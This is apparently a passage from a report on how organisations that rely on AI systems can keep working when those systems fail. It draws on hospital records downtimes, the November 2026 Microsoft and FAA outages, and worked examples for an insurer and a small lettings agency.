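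This works less well once customers learn that the answer moves them up the queue. If 200 say no, the team can't keep up, and somebody has to phone them to check. Some claims also become urgent while they wait. A slow leak, for example, can bring down a ceiling. The insurer therefore needs a maximum wait for the other claims, and should work out before an emergency whether it could meet that limit.

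### How hospitals work without electronic records

Hospitals have more experience with fallbacks than most organisations because their electronic record systems fail fairly often. These systems are not AI, but staff depend on them for information such as prescriptions, allergies and test results.

When the records system fails, a manager declares a "downtime" and wards switch to pre-printed forms. Many hospitals keep a computer on each ward that regularly saves a summary of every patient and can print it without the network. Doctors write orders by hand, runners carry them to the laboratory and the pharmacy, and the laboratory phones through urgent results. When the system returns, staff type in what happened during the downtime, including every dose of medicine, because a nurse could repeat a dose that wasn't recorded.

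Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014) surveyed a group of American healthcare organisations and received 50 replies. Nearly all the respondents had suffered an unplanned downtime in the previous three years, and 70% had suffered one that lasted more than eight hours. Three reported that a downtime had injured at least one patient. Most had adopted some of the recommended preparations, but very few were universal.

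Staff may not follow a procedure even when one exists. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 reports of patient safety incidents and found 76 that described a downtime. Nearly half concerned laboratory tests, and in many of these staff mixed up patients or a result didn't reach the right person. In 35 of the 76, the hospital had no procedure or staff didn't follow it, while in 21 staff carried it out successfully. This suggests that preparation matters, but the reports can't be used to measure how much harm it prevents, because people rarely file one when everything goes well.

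The strongest evidence of deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay compared older American patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times. About four in 100 patients died in hospital during attacks, compared with three in 100 at other times. An attack can also disable scanners and phones, so the loss of records probably accounts for only part of the increase.

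The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for about four weeks after a cyberattack in October 2020. Its phones ran over the same network and also failed. The hospital's president, Stephen Leffler, later told Congress that staff had bought walkie-talkies at an electronics shop. US government guidance has advised hospitals to keep enough paper forms on a ward for at least eight hours, but the Vermont outage lasted about 80 times as long. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them to prepare to go without critical technology for four weeks or longer.

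If a hospital stores its fallback plan on its network, staff can lose the plan and the phone numbers in it at the same time as the records. PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*, a post about an earlier outage, recommends keeping a single printed page. The company sells IT services, but this advice costs almost nothing to follow. The page should name the people who can order the switch to the fallback, give their phone numbers and say where the forms are. It should also carry a date, because a printed page can stay on the wall after the people named on it have left.

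### Two outages in November 2026

Microsoft's online office services began to fail around midday US time on Thursday 12 November. Associated Press' *Microsoft updates effort to fully restore service after global outage* (2026) describes problems with Outlook email, the messaging service Teams and the AI assistant Copilot in more than 70 countries. Email was down for almost 24 hours, but Microsoft lost no messages, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The company said an earlier network upgrade had introduced a fault that surfaced after a later change, and that the outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents. Its interim report listed three separate problems that had coincided.

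Many organisations fell back on the telephone, according to Kerner's *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (2026). British police asked people to phone in urgent reports. Newsday's *Microsoft outage on LI* (2026) reported that the city of Glen Cove, near New York, told residents to ring city hall, and that nearby Southampton used a separate alert system to reach its employees and almost 8,000 residents. Emergency crews around Phoenix kept answering calls, according to Caffrey's *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* (2026). Most of the Long Island offices and schools that Newsday covered described little or no interruption to essential services. That is encouraging, but they were judging their own performance, and a day without email is a fairly mild test.

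The telephone was a poorer substitute when work depended on documents. A planning board on Long Island delayed a vote on an Amazon warehouse by four weeks because officials had not received some residents' emailed comments. A judge in Manchester sent a jury home. British pharmacies warned of delays because doctors might be unable to email prescriptions. *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Ireland's health service agreed alternative prescription arrangements with medical organisations. A health service can agree such arrangements before an outage, so that patients don't have to wait for the negotiations.

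During the outage, staff also had trouble getting into some of Southampton's other systems, because those systems sent login codes by email. A deployer should check that its staff can receive any login codes and log in to the fallback when the main system is down.

On Friday 13 November, a flood of data destabilised the network that connects American air traffic control centres. The problem affected 17 of the 22 regional centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the stop did not directly cause all of them.

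The companies involved disagree about the cause. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the agency head's testimony to Congress on 1 December that a contractor's technician tried to connect a new router to a fibre line without realising the line was faulty. When he forced the change through, he set off a cascade on a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of one of them says its device worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, adds that officials did not link the failure to the FAA's new AI planning system, which the agency had extended nationwide three days earlier.

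The FAA fell back on a reduced service, accepting no new flights and landing those already in the air. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls the decision a precaution. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) report in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the aircraft landed using "well-known procedures". Experts told them that pilots can talk to each other by radio, that many aircraft have satellite phones, and that a control tower can signal with lights, but their comments don't show which of these anyone used that day.

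The FAA's backup communications run on the same network as the main ones, which Roda identifies as a design weakness. Once flights resumed, ground crews working with radios and paper slowed the airlines' recovery, according to Lin (2026) in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*. Methods that can keep a service safe for an afternoon may be too slow to clear thousands of delayed cases, so a fallback plan should also cover the days after the system comes back.

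AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to some other failures that month. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that outages at several banks and in an internal National Security Agency system were linked to botched fixes for security flaws. AI models had sped up the discovery of such flaws, and technical teams were rushing to fix them.

### Work that staff can take over halfway

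A hospital ward can carry on after its computers fail because it already has a recent summary of each patient, in a format nurses use every day. An AI system can write similar summaries at fixed points in its work. The insurer's system could enter the rooms, areas and prices on the worksheet adjusters use to value claims by hand, and note what it has yet to check. If the system stops, an adjuster can finish the claim from that worksheet.

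The insurer should calculate the payment from the worksheet, so that an adjuster who corrects the worksheet also corrects the payment. This would require some programming and might slow processing slightly. Payments may also be less accurate if the system uses information that doesn't fit on the worksheet, so the insurer should compare the two methods before switching.

For software, the practitioners reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues suggest recording the reasons for each design, keeping changes small enough to review, and setting up "comprehension gates", which hold a change until somebody understands it. They also want teams to share what they know. A developer doesn't need to understand every part of a program, as long as a colleague understands the rest. A sensible gate might therefore require two people to explain each important change, so that one is available when the other is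 away.

In an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, cited in the review, people who let AI steer their work completed the tasks but were significantly worse at explaining them. Requiring an explanation at a gate can therefore reveal gaps in understanding that working code doesn't. The gates are practitioners' proposals, and the review didn't measure their effects, so we don't know whether they prevent trouble later.

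Splitting a large change into small ones makes it easier to understand but doesn't reduce the total reading. At three seconds a line, five developers who each read for an hour a day can get through 6,000 lines. If their AI agents produce 20,000 lines a day, the team has to slow the agents down or choose which parts to read. It could start with the code that moves money or deletes records, and rely on tests for the rest. Security teams have the same difficulty. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that there were so many fixes that staff didn't always have time to test every one fully.

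### Switching off one part and leaving with the data

The second hypothetical insurer couldn't suspend its risk model without disturbing prices and fraud checks. It could give each program that uses the model's scores its own switch and rule for working without them. The pricing software might repeat last year's price, and the fraud program might send only claims above £5,000 to a clerk. Both rules are cruder than the model, but the head of underwriting would know what happens when she suspends it.

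Testing every combination of switches quickly becomes impractical, since ten programs have 1,024 combinations. The insurer can instead test with the scores turned off for one program at a time, and then for all ten at once, which takes 11 tests. These tests miss some awkward combinations but cover the two most likely situations, a fault in one connection and the loss of the model.

A contract can make it easier to leave a provider. Useful terms include notice before the provider changes or withdraws a model, continued service for some months after the contract ends, and the return of data and logs in a format that other software can read. A small customer often can't negotiate these, but it can compare what providers offer before it signs. But no notice period would have delayed the government order that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

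The deployer should export its data on a schedule, while it still has access. It should also test the export by using it, for instance to settle ten claims. A file may open and still be useless if it lists customers by a code that only the provider's system can translate. During the Microsoft outage, one American business reached its files through a backup system and finished its project slightly late, according to Newsday.

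### Disruption and competition

Managers may object that drills take staff away from customers, and that switching off a reliable system causes mistakes the system would have avoided. In a hospital, such a mistake could injure someone.

A deployer can avoid much of the disruption by practising when the system would be off anyway. Hospitals regularly shut down their electronic records for maintenance, usually at night, and ward staff can use that time to practise working on paper. A deployer can also start with one team or one type of case. Practice at quiet times is easier than a real emergency, so the deployer will eventually need to test the fallback at a busier time. But if it can't risk even an hour without the AI on a quiet morning, it should assume that an unplanned outage would go badly.

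The other objection is that competitors who skip these measures will save money. For the insurer, the unaided half-days and the reserve of former adjusters cost £49,400 a year, or 20p per claim. That is about 3% of the £1.53 million it saves by employing 34 fewer adjusters. If it has one ten-day suspension every five years, the measures cost £247,000 per suspension, plus £28,000 for taking 14 former adjusters away from their usual jobs. Those 14 settle 3,500 claims during the suspension, at about £79 each. Keeping all 34 adjusters in reserve would have cost £900 per claim. If the former adjusters work at only half their old speed, the £79 roughly doubles, which is still far below £900.

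Even so, a competitor that doesn't maintain a fallback may do better. Its customers bear much of the harm when claims go unpaid, and they can't tell in advance which insurer has a working fallback. If both insurers rent the same model, a failure affects both on the same day, so the unprepared one may lose few customers to its rival. Large customers can change this by asking for drill reports before they sign. When patients or benefit claimants can't choose their provider, only a legal duty is likely to have the same effect.

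### What a small deployer could do first

A small organisation can't maintain a second system or a reserve of trained staff, but it can still take the simpler measures. Suppose a lettings agency with five employees uses an AI system to answer tenants' repair requests and book plumbers and electricians.

| Measure | What it preserves | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Print a page saying who may switch the system off, which repairs are urgent and whom to phone | Authority, another way to do the work | An afternoon, then an hour each quarter |
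| Save a copy of tenants' details, open repairs and appointments outside the provider's system | Readable information | 15 minutes a day |
| Have one person handle requests without the AI for a morning, a different person each week | Skill | Four hours a week |
| Switch the system off for two hours in a quiet week | Shows whether the other measures work | Ten hours, once or twice a year |

The printed page comes first because it still works if the internet, the power and the provider all fail. The copy of the data comes next because the agency can't make one after losing access. The agency should keep that copy locked or encrypted, since a list of tenants with their addresses and phone numbers would be useful to a burglar. The unaided mornings cost the most, and they can wait a few months because the staff will still remember how they used to do the job.

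The agency shouldn't wait for any of this before protecting tenants in danger. From the first day the agency uses the AI system, a tenant who smells gas needs an emergency number that doesn't go through it.
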